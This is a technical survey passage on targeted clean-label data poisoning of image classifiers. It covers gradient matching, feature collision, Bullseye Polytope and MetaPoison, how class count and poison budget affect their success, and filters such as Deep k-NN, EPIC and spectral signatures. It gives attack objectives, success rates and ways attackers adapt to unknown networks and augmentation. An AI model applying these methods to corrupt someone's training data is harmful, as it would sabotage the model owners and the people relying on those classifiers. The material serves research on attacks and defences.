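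### Matching the training gradient

A cheaper method imitates the gradient that a bird mislabelled "dog" would produce in training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, alter real dogs so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. The attack minimises

1 − cos(∇L(t, base class; θ), Σᵢ ∇L(pᵢ, base class; θ))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point exactly the same way.

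Let g_t be the gradient of the target's loss under the wrong label, and g_p the gradient of the loss on the poison images. A training step of size α along the poison gradient changes the weights by −αg_p. To a first approximation, this changes the target's loss under the wrong label by −α(g_t · g_p), which is negative whenever the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees. Fitting the poison dogs therefore also trains the network to classify the bird as a dog. The clean images in the batch have the opposite effect, so the poison's effect has to be larger than theirs.

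The method compares the directions of gradients because their sizes vary greatly during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that training will approach a stationary point of the target's wrong-label loss if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. But the attacker enforces the alignment only at the weights of one trained network, and the evidence that it carries over to a new network is experimental. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, while in one trained on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

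Without a limit on pixel changes, the perfect poison image would be the target itself with the base-class label, because its gradient would match the one the attacker wants at every setting of the weights. Blending is closely related, since it visibly changes an image part of the way toward the target.

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned. They tested each attack on ten targets, training eight new networks per target.

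| Attack | Six-layer network, bound 32 | ResNet-18, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision objective | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

Feature collision fails on ResNet-18 but works about half the time on the small network, so the rule that it can't survive training from scratch has exceptions, at least for shallow networks and large changes. Feature collision matches only the output of the last feature layer, computed with one set of weights. Gradient matching uses the gradients for the weights of every layer, which probably helps it on deeper networks.

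The method also works on ImageNet. At a bound of 8, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave an 80% success rate on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. That is about 640 images, roughly half the size of the largest ImageNet classes.

More recent tests on CIFAR-10 confirm that gradient matching works well on average but inconsistently. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, it succeeded 78.94% of the time over 900 pairings of an airplane image with a wrong label. It worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairings, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of the pairings.

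### What the attacker pays for hiding the target

Unlike a plain blend, all the attacks above need a network similar to the victim's, and they succeed less often when it is less similar. Bullseye Polytope's success rate dropped to between 20% and 25% on frozen networks when the substitute networks shared no training images with the victim's pretrained network. Gradient matching with a bound of 8 succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the network used to prepare the poison, and in 8% on VGG11. Preparing the images on six networks of three types, including VGG11, raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

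The attacker also has to anticipate the training procedure. When the victim augmented the training images and the attacker had not allowed for it, the success rate of gradient matching fell to 32.5%. Applying random crops and flips while preparing the poison brought it back to 91.25%.

Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier without revealing the network, was a harder test. MetaPoison succeeded there in more than 15% of trials with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 32. The base class was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them.

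Computation matters most for MetaPoison. Huang and colleagues needed about six GPU-hours to make 500 poison images for CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this work equals roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, and that attacking ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days, compared with less than four GPU-hours for their own method. Huang and colleagues count 12,000 passes through the network per image for the optimised blends of Shafahi and colleagues, compared with 5,760 for MetaPoison, excluding the training of MetaPoison's 24 networks.

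The last limitation is that the attack depends on one exact photograph. The blended attack had the same limitation, as the mirrored target showed, and removing the overlay doesn't fix it.

### Targets seen from other angles

To attack an object instead of a single photograph, Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's features in their formula with the average features of several photographs of the object. They tested this on photographs of cars on a turntable, taken every 3 to 4 degrees. With five photographs of a car and five poisoned frog images, the attack on frozen networks succeeded for 49.56% of the unseen angles, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph.

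Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, studied the same problem for training from scratch. They first applied gradient matching to a single view of a car and found that it worked well only when the test views included angles close to the original.

Their explanation concerns the size of the gradients, which the cosine ignores. Correctly labelled dogs produce small gradients, so the poison may push in the right direction but too weakly to affect other views of the car. They therefore minimise a product:

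‖g_p − g_t‖² × (1 − cos(g_p, g_t))

Here g_p is the average gradient over the poison images, and g_t is the average over the known views. The first factor favours poison gradients that are as large as the target's, and the second keeps them pointing in the same direction. The attacker also retrains the substitute network on the poisoned data several times during the optimisation.

They supplied ten views of each car and tested the attack on the rest, about 90 per car. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at a bound of 16, the product formula succeeded on 83% of unseen views, averaged over four architectures, compared with 64% for the cosine alone. Most of the advantage came from one small network, where the rate rose from 30% to 76%. On ResNet-18 it rose from 82% to 90%. On ordinary networks, having ten views instead of one may therefore matter more than the product formula.

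The results were weaker on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 56% for the product and 48% for the cosine. A single trial on the whole of ImageNet gave 99%, but one trial is weak evidence of the average. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also photographed five objects of their own in two places, with changes in lighting and background. Given 20 photographs of each object, the attack succeeded on 55% of the remaining photographs.

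Small optimised changes prepared on an older network can also work against victims with newer architectures. Poison images prepared on VGG11 worked on 61% of unseen views when the victim was LeViT-384, which combines convolutions with a transformer's attention layers, and on 41% when it was Swin V2, a larger vision transformer.

Wrong guesses about augmentation still reduced the attack's success. When the attacker allowed for augmentation and the victim didn't use it, success on ResNet-18 fell from 90% to 34%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim will augment is better off not allowing for it, which gave 63% success when the victim augmented and 79% when the victim didn't.

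Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses small changes but does not always use varied views. *SAGE* tests its defence against feature collision and gradient matching at bounds of 8, 16 and 22, and describes 8 and 16 as common choices. Like *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, it scores each of these attacks on one fixed photograph, so neither paper's results show how often the attack would work on a new picture of the same object.

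## How the number of classes changes the attack

Nearly all the success rates so far come from classifiers with two or ten classes. ImageNet classifiers have 1,000, and a face-recognition system may have to distinguish even more people. It isn't obvious whether increasing the number of classes, C, helps the attacker. Extra classes add weights that can adapt to the poison, but they also add wrong labels that don't count as success and make the base class a smaller part of the training data.

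### More weights in the final layer

Shafahi and colleagues argue that more classes can help the attacker in transfer learning, where the features stay frozen and the attack works if the final layer can fit the poison image. A final layer with n features and C classes has n × C weights, and they treat N training images as N equations that those weights must satisfy. They conclude that the layer can fit every image, including the poison, if N is no larger than n × C and no two images are identical. Each new class adds n weights, which by their argument lets the layer fit more images.

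To check this, they added 900 cat photographs to their dog-and-fish task. That gave 2,700 clean images and 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights. They picked 100 test images at random as targets and made one poison image for each. All 100 attacks succeeded. Accuracy on clean test images was 96.4%, compared with 99.5% for the two-class task before poisoning. Cats and dogs look more alike than dogs and fish, which probably explains most of that drop.

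In the test, the attack still worked with three classes. The success rate with two classes was already 100%, so the test couldn't show any improvement from adding a third.

The count itself also has a problem, which Shafahi and colleagues don't discuss. An image gets the right label only if its class outscores each of the C − 1 others, so N images impose N × (C − 1) conditions instead of N. The number of useful weights is slightly smaller than n × C, because adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights raises all the scores equally and changes no label. That leaves n × (C − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

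n(C − 1) / N(C − 1) = n / N

and C drops out. By this count, what matters is the number of features per training image, and a new class adds no features.

The original count can wrongly predict a perfect fit. Suppose the network computes a single feature, and three training images have the values 1, 2 and 3 with the labels "frog", "dog" and "frog". With 100 classes there are 100 weights for three images, which is enough for a perfect fit according to the count. But the frog score minus any other score is a linear function of the feature, so if "frog" has the highest score at 1 and 3, it also has the highest score at 2. The image labeled "dog" is then misclassified, however many classes are added.

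The two-class experiment had 1,801 training images and 2,048 features, so the layer could fit any labels as long as no image's features were a linear combination of the others'. The three-class experiment had 2,701 images, more than the number of features, so this guarantee no longer applied. The layer still fitted them, which is unsurprising because real classes are easier to separate than randomly labelled groups of points. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem implies that a flat boundary can almost always separate even two random groups if the number of points is clearly below twice the number of dimensions, or about 4,100 here.

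Each new class also adds images, though, which reduces this spare capacity. At 900 images per class, the fifth class takes the total past 4,100. In the extreme case of ImageNet, there are over 600 images per feature, so there is no reason to expect a final layer on InceptionV3 to fit arbitrary labels. The original count implies that it could, because ImageNet's 1.28 million images are fewer than the layer's 2,048,000 weights.

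*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* contains a different argument that could favour the attacker, though the paper doesn't present it that way. It uses a theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu about the least poison that can hold a network at a chosen set of weights, w. Training settles only where the pull of the clean images and the pull of the poison cancel out. This requires

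poison share ≥ (w · g) / W((C − 1)/e)

where g is the average gradient of the loss on the clean images, e is about 2.718, and W is Lambert's function, which gives the number v for which v × eᵛ equals the number in brackets. The denominator is the strongest pull that one poison image can exert against the clean data. It is about 0.28 for two classes, 1.1 for ten and 4.4 for 1,000.

The pull grows with C because an image has little effect on training once its own class has nearly all the probability. With 1,000 classes, an image's own class can be far more probable than any other class while the other 999 still have a large total probability. If nothing else changed, going from ten classes to 1,000 would cut the minimum share to a quarter of its original value.

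Changing the number of classes also changes both w and g. The bound is only the minimum amount of poison an attack needs, and it covers poison of any kind, including images that no labeller would accept, so an attacker who has that much may still fail. The paper uses the bound to estimate which base class would be easiest for a given target, which is safer than using it to compare classifiers with different numbers of classes.

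### One wrong label among many

With two classes, a misclassified target can only get the label the attacker wants, so every misclassified fish in the dog-and-fish experiment was a success. With more classes, the target can be misclassified and still not get that label. If the poison only pushed the target out of its own class and the classifier then chose among the other labels at random, the attack would succeed one time in C − 1, where C is the number of classes. That is 1 in 9 for CIFAR-10, 1 in 199 for TinyImageNet and 1 in 999 for ImageNet.

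Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison to alter training images from the target's own class so that the network would misclassify the target, without specifying which wrong label it should get. Their example is someone who submits altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system to avoid being identified later. The poison made up 10% of CIFAR-10, as many images as one class contains. Across 20 networks per class, the target bird was misclassified every time and the target airplane 95% of the time. The wrong labels were spread over several classes with no clear majority, so an attacker who wanted a specific label, such as "dog", would have failed in most of these runs.

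Every poison image in a blended attack carries the base-class label, so the attack pulls the target towards that class rather than in a random direction. The 1-in-9 figure is therefore useful as a baseline, not as a forecast. The 60% success rate for birds blended into dogs is far above that baseline.

Accidental successes also become rarer as classes are added. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with augmentation misclassifies about 5% of test images, so a randomly chosen wrong label matches its answer about 0.6% of the time. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a VGG16 network misclassified 41% of TinyImageNet test images, but with 199 wrong labels to choose from, a random one would match only 0.2% of the time.

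How much the extra rivals matter depends on the quality of the collision. With a perfect collision they make no difference, because the target always gets the poison image's label. When the features differ slightly, the base class needs a large enough lead over each rival separately. For a rival c, a sufficient lead is

s_base(p) − s_c(p) > ‖w_base − w_c‖ × ‖f(t) − f(p)‖

where p is the poison image, t is the target, and the double bars mean length. One rival that overtakes the base class is enough to ruin the attack.

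The number of classes that resemble the target is probably a better guide to the attack's difficulty than the total number of classes, C. Most classes are implausible labels for a given image. A classifier is unlikely to label a photograph of a robin "teapot", however its weights change. But ImageNet has dozens of bird species, so a misclassified robin could easily be labelled as another songbird rather than a dog.

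The number of classes matters more directly for universal backdoors, which let an attacker make the classifier assign an image to any class by choosing the right trigger. Each added class is one more label that some trigger has to produce. An attacker with a blended target wants one label for one photograph, regardless of the number of classes.

### A smaller share of the training data

In a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes, each class is 0.1% of the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons a tenth of the base class then controls only 0.01% of the dataset, far less than poisoning papers usually study. Huang and colleagues add that even poisoning the whole class may not be enough. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, MetaPoison's success rate fell most steeply as the poisoned share of the dataset dropped from 1% to 0.1%. The attack still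 worked some of the time at 0.01% (five images), and on one network a single altered dog image was occasionally enough.

Even a tenth of a class may be optimistic. The full counts from the benchmark's Google Images search show how many of the first 100 results for each class name came from the largest sources.

| Search term | Largest source | Two largest together | Five largest together |
|---|---|---|---|
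| airplane | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| automobile | 9 | 16 | 31 |
| bird | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| cat | 8 | 16 | 29 |
| deer | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| dog | 14 | 23 | 36 |
| frog | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| horse | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| ship | 9 | 15 | 29 |
| truck | 9 | 15 | 30 |

Dogs were the only class for which one source supplied more than a tenth of the results. An attacker who controlled the two largest sources would control more than a tenth for every class except frogs. These classes are all common things, such as trucks, which appear on thousands of websites. A dataset with 1,000 classes has to include obscure ones, and a single specialist site might supply a large part of the pictures of a rare beetle. An attacker who controlled that site could control a much larger share of the class than the table suggests.

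The percentage also shrinks partly because the rest of the dataset grows, even though the attacker has as many poison images as before. A tenth of an ImageNet class is about 130 images, more than twice the 50 that worked on CIFAR-10. Whether the larger dataset weakens the attack depends on how the added images affect the model's weights.

Feature collision's success rate on a frozen network fell from 93% to 14% when the training set grew from 2,500 to 25,000 images. Both sets had ten classes, so the larger one contained many more clean images of the target's class and the base class. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how adding unrelated classes would affect the attack.

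With a frozen network, unrelated classes should matter less. Training on a photograph of a teapot lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. If "bird" and "dog" both have a probability near zero, the teapot hardly changes the weights that distinguish them. This argument is weaker when all layers train, because the teapots then affect the features of every image. It also leaves out how far apart the poison images are during training. In batches of 128, a poison image appears about once every eight batches when there are 50 among 50,000 images, and about once every 80 when there are 130 among 1.28 million, which gives the clean images more steps to undo its effect.

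Poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough to attack a classifier, as Geiping and colleagues showed with 0.05% of ImageNet. But those images made up about half of the base class, and Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even a tenth a lot.

Huang and colleagues suggest getting around the limit by hiding poison in many classes at once. They altered 500 images in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, optimised to make a network give a target bird one chosen wrong label. They tried each of the nine possible labels and trained 60 networks for each. On average, the chosen label won 40% to 50% of the votes, far more than one in nine, but this took 5,000 altered images. With 500 images from a single class, the same method had reached 40% to 90%, depending on the network and the classes.

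This trick doesn't work with a plain blend. Overlaying a faint bird on a picture labelled "truck" can only teach the classifier to link the bird to trucks. Using that picture to make the classifier more likely to label the bird "dog" takes optimised changes like those MetaPoison computes. An attacker who relies on the overlay therefore has to find all the poison images in the one class they want the classifier to predict.

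### Which two classes the attacker chooses

How easy an attack is can vary between classifiers with the same number of classes, and between pairs of classes within one classifier. Shafahi and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the pair matters. They say they tested a second pair to verify that success doesn't depend on the class, but their supplement describes the attack on birds with dogs as more successful than the attack on airplanes with frogs. With 30 trials at each setting, the difference between success rates of about 60% and 53% is too small to show whether the pair matters.

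Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials on airplanes and frogs alone and 100 on random pairs of classes. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on the fixed pair and 92% on the random pairs, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in 50. In the same comparison for Convex Polytope, with frogs as targets and ships as bases, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on the fixed pair and 88% on random pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. These results show a moderate change for the first attack and no clear change for the second, although Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates "change dramatically" when the pairs are random.

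In the widest survey of class pairs, Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on all 100 combinations of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Ten of these are trivial because they pair a class with itself, so the label the attacker wants is already correct. For the other 90, they used the first five test images of each target class and trained two networks from scratch per image. Attacks could succeed on every pair. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. Trucks were also the weakest base class, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the strongest. The two pairs from *Poison Frogs!* were about average, with the bird and dog pair slightly easier than the airplane and frog pair.

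To save computing time, the experiments used only a tenth of CIFAR-10 for training and poisoned 10% of that. If this subset was balanced, the attacker altered every image of the base class. The ranking may be different when most of the base class is clean. It also rests on very few photographs, since the finding that trucks are hard is based on only five of them.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues kept the pair of classes fixed and used poisoned frog images to attack 20 airplane images. Success varied widely from one airplane to the next, and they concluded that it depends more on the specific target than on the choice of classes. Some of the apparent differences between pairs therefore probably come from the particular five images that represented each class.

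Some base classes make the attack easier than others, and an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the target gets can choose the easiest. With ten classes there are nine possible base classes, and with 1,000 there are 999, so the easiest one is likely to be easier in the larger dataset. In a large dataset it may well be similar to the target's class, such as another species of bird when the target is a robin. The similarity also makes the blending harder to notice, because a faint robin is less visible on a thrush than on a truck.

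The attacker doesn't have to try them all. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* describes a measure called poisoning distance, which needs only a clean network:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target under the wrong label.
2. Move all the weights one step of size η against that gradient.
3. Search for the smallest η at which the network gives the target the wrong label.

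The paper reports that this distance helps predict which base class is easiest for a given target. An attacker can calculate it for every class without making any poison images, and the classifier's owner can use it just as well to find vulnerable images. Having more classes to choose from doesn't help an attacker who needs one specific label, such as the name of an employee who is allowed into a building.

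### Comparing CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the same attacks on a dataset with ten classes and on TinyImageNet, which has 200. For transfer learning on TinyImageNet, they pretrained networks on the first 100 classes and trained a new final layer on the other 100, so that comparison is between ten classes and 100. The TinyImageNet networks trained from scratch had all 200 classes. "Known" means the victim used the attacker's own pretrained network, and "unknown" means the victim used a network with a different architecture.

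| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | TinyImageNet, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | TinyImageNet, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 49% | 7% | 2% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 14% | 7% | 1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 100% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

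When the attacker knew the network, feature collision did more than twice as well on the dataset with more classes, while Convex Polytope did less than half as well. The older CIFAR-10 figures in the appendix show the same trend. If the number of classes had a strong effect of its own, it would have to help one attack and hurt another that works on similar principles.

The number of classes is only one of the things that changed between the two datasets:

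| | CIFAR-10, transfer | TinyImageNet, transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 10 | 200 |
| Training images | 2,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Poison images | 25 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Share of all images | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Share of the base class | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Image size | 32×32 | 64×64 | 32×32 | 64×64 |
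| Attacker's network | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |

The difference in poison budget complicates the comparison most. The attacker could poison half of the base class on TinyImageNet and a tenth of it on CIFAR-10, but the TinyImageNet budget was a smaller share of the whole training set. The benchmark also tested feature collision on CIFAR-10 with larger budgets, which allows a rough comparison on more equal terms. The success rate was 59% with 100 poison images and 93% with 250. Half of the CIFAR-10 base class would have been 125 images, so the success rate at that budget probably lies between these two figures.

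| What is held equal | Feature collision on CIFAR-10 | Feature collision on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all training images (0.5%) | probably below 22% | 49% |
| Share of the base class (50%) | probably 59–93% | 49% |
| Number of poison images (250) | 93% | 49% |

Whether the dataset with more classes looks easier or harder to attack depends on how one measures the budget. Convex Polytope also does worse on TinyImageNet by the second and third measures. On CIFAR-10 it reached 38% with 100 poison images and 49% with 250, compared with 14% on TinyImageNet.

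TinyImageNet's larger images could favour the attacker. The benchmark allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 on both datasets, but a 64×64 image has four times as many values as a 32×32 one. Having more values to adjust should make it easier to match the target's features without exceeding the bound.

The difference in networks is another possible explanation, especially for Bullseye Polytope's jump from 2.3% to 44%. The CIFAR-10 figures for training from scratch are averages over three architectures, and the attacker prepared the poison for only one of them, ResNet-18. On TinyImageNet, the victim used the same architecture as the attacker. A fairer comparison uses only the ResNet-18 results from CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope then still rises sharply, from 3% to 44%, but gradient matching falls from 45% to 32%. The TinyImageNet figures come from only 25 trials, so the true rate behind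 the 44% could be anywhere from 24% to 65%. The fall for gradient matching could also be due to chance.

Geiping and colleagues found an even bigger difference between a small six-layer network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the Bullseye Polytope objective, though they used a larger pixel bound for the small network. Switching from ResNet-18 to VGG16 could therefore account for much of the jump on TinyImageNet.

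The benchmark's limit on pixel changes rules out a 30% overlay, so these results don't measure how well a visible blend would work with 100 or 200 classes.

### Adding classes to the same task

*Fawkes*, a tool that protects people from unwanted face recognition, provides a more direct test of the effect of the number of classes. A user, Alice, slightly alters all her photographs before posting them, so that their features resemble those of a very different person. A face-recognition system trained on these photographs learns the wrong features for Alice. When the system is later given an unaltered picture of her, it should identify her as someone else.

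In *Fawkes* (2020), the system failed to recognise the user 68% of the time when it had to distinguish between two people from PubFig, a dataset of public figures. With more than six people, it failed over 99% of the time. Adding people also adds training images, but this comparison isolates the effect of the number of classes much better than switching datasets would.

The system identifies Alice's real face as the person whose training photographs have the most similar features. Her altered training photographs are far from her real face in feature space, but if the only other person in the training set is even further away, the system may still answer "Alice". Adding people makes it more likely that someone else is closer to her real face than her altered photographs are, in which case the system names that person instead.

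For a blended target, the same geometry could work against the attacker. Alice succeeds if the system gives her any name except her own, so each additional person gives her another way to succeed. An attacker who wants a bird labelled "dog" fails if the network labels it "cat", so a new class near the bird adds a way for the attack to fail. Alice also alters all the photographs under her name, while the bird's class keeps thousands of clean images from which the network still learns what a bird looks like.

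A direct test of how the number of classes affects the blended attack would add classes to the training set a few at a time, while keeping the target, the poison images, the network and the number of images per class fixed. One version of the test should add classes similar to the target, and another should add unrelated classes. If the reasoning about rivals is right and the target is a bird, adding ten more kinds of bird should reduce the success rate much more than adding ten kinds of kitchen equipment.

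## Defences that look for poison images

The owner of a classifier can try to find the poison images and delete them. Correcting wrong labels doesn't help against a clean-label attack, and people can miss faint overlays, so most filters use the numbers that a network computes for each image.

### The Deep k-NN filter

Peri and colleagues designed a filter for feature collisions in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). It has four steps:

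1. Compute the features f(x) of every training image with an existing network.
2. For each image, find the k images whose features are closest to its own.
3. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
4. Remove the image if its own label isn't the most common one among them. A tie for first place is enough to keep it.

A feature collision gives a picture of a dog the features of a bird. Most of its neighbours in feature space are then birds, but it is labelled "dog", so the filter removes it.

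In their main test, Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 poison images for CIFAR-10, each image an optimised blend, and counted only sets that had changed the target's label when there was no defence. With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poison images and 0.6% of the clean ones, and all 16 attacks failed. That 0.6% is about 300 clean images for each set of 50 poison images, or roughly six for every poison image. A simpler filter, which removed the 1% of each class farthest from the class average, removed 395 poison images and stopped half of the attacks.

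They also tested the filter on 102 groups of five Convex Polytope poison images, with each group hidden in a training set of about 500 images. With k = 50, the filter removed all 510 poison images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

In the blended test, the network that computed the features had trained only on clean data. An owner who fine-tunes a trusted network has such features, but one who trains from scratch on suspect data may not. In Shafahi and colleagues' plots, the poison images moved into the base class during training, so a filter that used the poisoned network's features would probably find them close to other base-class images and keep them.

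### How many neighbours to count

Suppose that 50 poison images labelled "dog" lie close together among the bird images, and k is 101. Each poison image has at most 49 other poison images among its neighbours, so at least 52 neighbours are clean. If those 52 are all labelled "bird", they outnumber the "dog" labels and the filter removes the poison image. If k were 49, all the neighbours of each poison image could be other poison images, and the filter would then keep all 50.

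Setting k above twice the number of poison images only stops them from forming a majority. If the 52 clean neighbours were 40 birds and 12 cats, "dog" would still be the most common label. Peri and colleagues say they didn't see this in practice, because features usually cluster by class.

Aghakhani and colleagues measured the effect of k on their own attack, Bullseye Polytope, with a frozen network and 500 training images:

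| k | Success with 5 poison images | Success with 10 poison images |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.25% |
| 4 | 14.75% | 46.75% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 31.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 18 | 0% | 3% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.25% |

In both columns the attack stops working when k is about twice the number of poison images. The owner doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class.

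A k that large can make the filter remove the wrong images when some classes are small. Suppose the training set in the example above has only 30 birds. A poison dog then has at most 30 birds among its 101 neighbours, but it can have 49 other poison dogs, so the filter keeps it. A clean bird has at most 29 other birds among its neighbours, and the 50 poison dogs nearby outnumber them, so the filter deletes it.

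In Peri and colleagues' test, the filter protected less well when the target's class had under 70% as many images as the others. Copying the images of small classes until every class was the same size made the protection nearly perfect again. They shrank only the target's class, though. If the base class is the small one, copying its images also copies the poison.

The target may also belong to none of the classifier's classes. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets for a classifier with no flower class, so the poison images had no large group of correctly labelled neighbours to outvote them. With k = 50, no attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 targets succeeded, but 66% of those on the flower targets did. Stopping the flower attacks required a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean images.

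### Blends whose features stay in the base class

A plain blend contains no changes optimised to move the image's features. If a dog image with a faint bird blended over it still has the features of a dog, its nearest neighbours are dogs and Deep k-NN keeps it.

With a frozen network, such an image also hardly affects training, so the blends that escape the filter probably affect the target least.

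This is less certain when all layers train. The overlay can affect the target through the early layers, even if the blend's final features looked ordinary when the filter ran. Quiring and Rieck's visible blends may have worked without optimisation, and if so, similar blends might pass the filter and still change the target's label. No published work appears to have tested this, which could be done by running the filter on plain blends at several opacities and then training on the images that pass.

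### Filters that use training behaviour

EPIC, the method of Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looks for poison images during training and doesn't need a clean network. It compares the images' gradients in four steps:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period.
2. Within each class, choose a set of central images, called medoids, so that most images have a medoid with a similar gradient.
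3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid, and drop each medoid that has no image but itself.
4. Continue training on the rest, and repeat the search every few epochs.

The method relies on how poison images made with small optimised changes behave during training. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest group of poison images that could make gradient matching work was about 8% of the 500. These effective images start from different base images and move towards the target's gradient along different paths. For part of training, they are isolated because their gradients resemble neither those of their class nor one another.

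On 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1% when a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch, but accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. With a frozen network, it cut the success rate of feature collision from 40% to zero in 20 trials without reducing accuracy.

Blended images might behave differently. To save time, EPIC uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. For an image with label y, that gradient is

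Σ_c q_c w_c − w_y

where q_c is the probability the network gives class c and w_c is that class's list of weights. If the network is already almost certain that a blend is a frog, the gradient is close to zero, like that of thousands of clean frogs. EPIC would then keep the blend, which would probably do little harm.

Optimised blends have larger gradients at first, but they all contain the same overlay, so their gradients could form a group. EPIC drops only isolated images and might therefore miss them. Yang and colleagues don't report a test with a visible overlay.

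### Filters built for triggers

Some older filters look for the trace that a trigger leaves in a network's features. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) takes the features h of all images with one label and finds v, the direction in which they vary most. In the form that *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses, each image then gets the score

s = (h − average h) · v

and the filter flags images with unusually high scores. This works when the trigger shifts the features of many images the same way. In CIFAR-10 tests with as few as 250 corrupted images, the filter often removed all of them.

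A one-image attack may use fewer images and leave a weaker trace. Shifting the features of a share p of a class by a distance d in one direction adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. To stand out from a natural spread of σ, d must be about 4.6σ when p is 5%, but about 10σ when p is 1%, as with 50 poison images in a class of 5,000. Small optimised changes may also shift each image in its own direction. Blended images share an overlay, which could make them easier to find this way.

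Spectral filters can also fail for reasons other than the number of poison images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on a backdoor attack whose poison images don't show the trigger. The class had about 800 images, including 100 poison images, and the filter was allowed to flag up to 135. It found none of the poison images for most pairs of classes and about half of them for one pair. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also says that feature-collision images defeat plain spectral filters.

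Activation clustering divides the features of each label's images into two groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that a poisoned network classifies ordinary images by what they show, but images with a trigger partly by the trigger, so their features form separate groups. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the clustering method always produces two groups. If only 1% of the dog images are poisoned, the split may separate close-ups from whole animals instead.

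Both filters still did better against gradient matching than this reasoning suggests. Yang and colleagues report these results for 200 epochs of training:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC, 10% of images as medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 20% of images as medoids | 1.0% | 89.7% |

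### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*SAGE* retested Deep k-NN and EPIC on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images, and compared them with its own filter. These are the averages at a pixel bound of 8:

| Attack | Deep k-NN: poison found / all removed | EPIC: poison found / all removed | SAGE: poison found / all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 34 / 221 | 388 / 9,192 | 490 / 995 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 65 / 252 | 448 / 9,243 | 500 / 847 |
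| Gradient matching | 19 / 205 | 58 / 19,405 | 482 / 844 |

Deep k-NN did far worse here than in its original test. One likely reason is that the bound kept many poison images from colliding with the target. Even without a defence, feature collision succeeded in only 15% of trials. Bullseye Polytope always succeeded, but it needs only the average of its poison images to match the target, so individual images can lie elsewhere.

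EPIC deleted 39% of the dataset but only 12% of the poison images when tested against gradient matching. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught more of the poison. This shows how much clean data the method can delete, but it doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' argument that only a few of the poison images matter.

The defended networks in this comparison were probably trained under different settings from the undefended ones, which could explain part of the fall in attack success. Gradient matching's success rate fell from 75% to 10% after Deep k-NN removed 19 of the 500 poison images, whereas Yang and colleagues saw a fall from 25% to 21% in a shorter training run. Accuracy also dropped from 94.9% to 89.7%, which is too much to be explained by the loss of 205 images out of 50,000.

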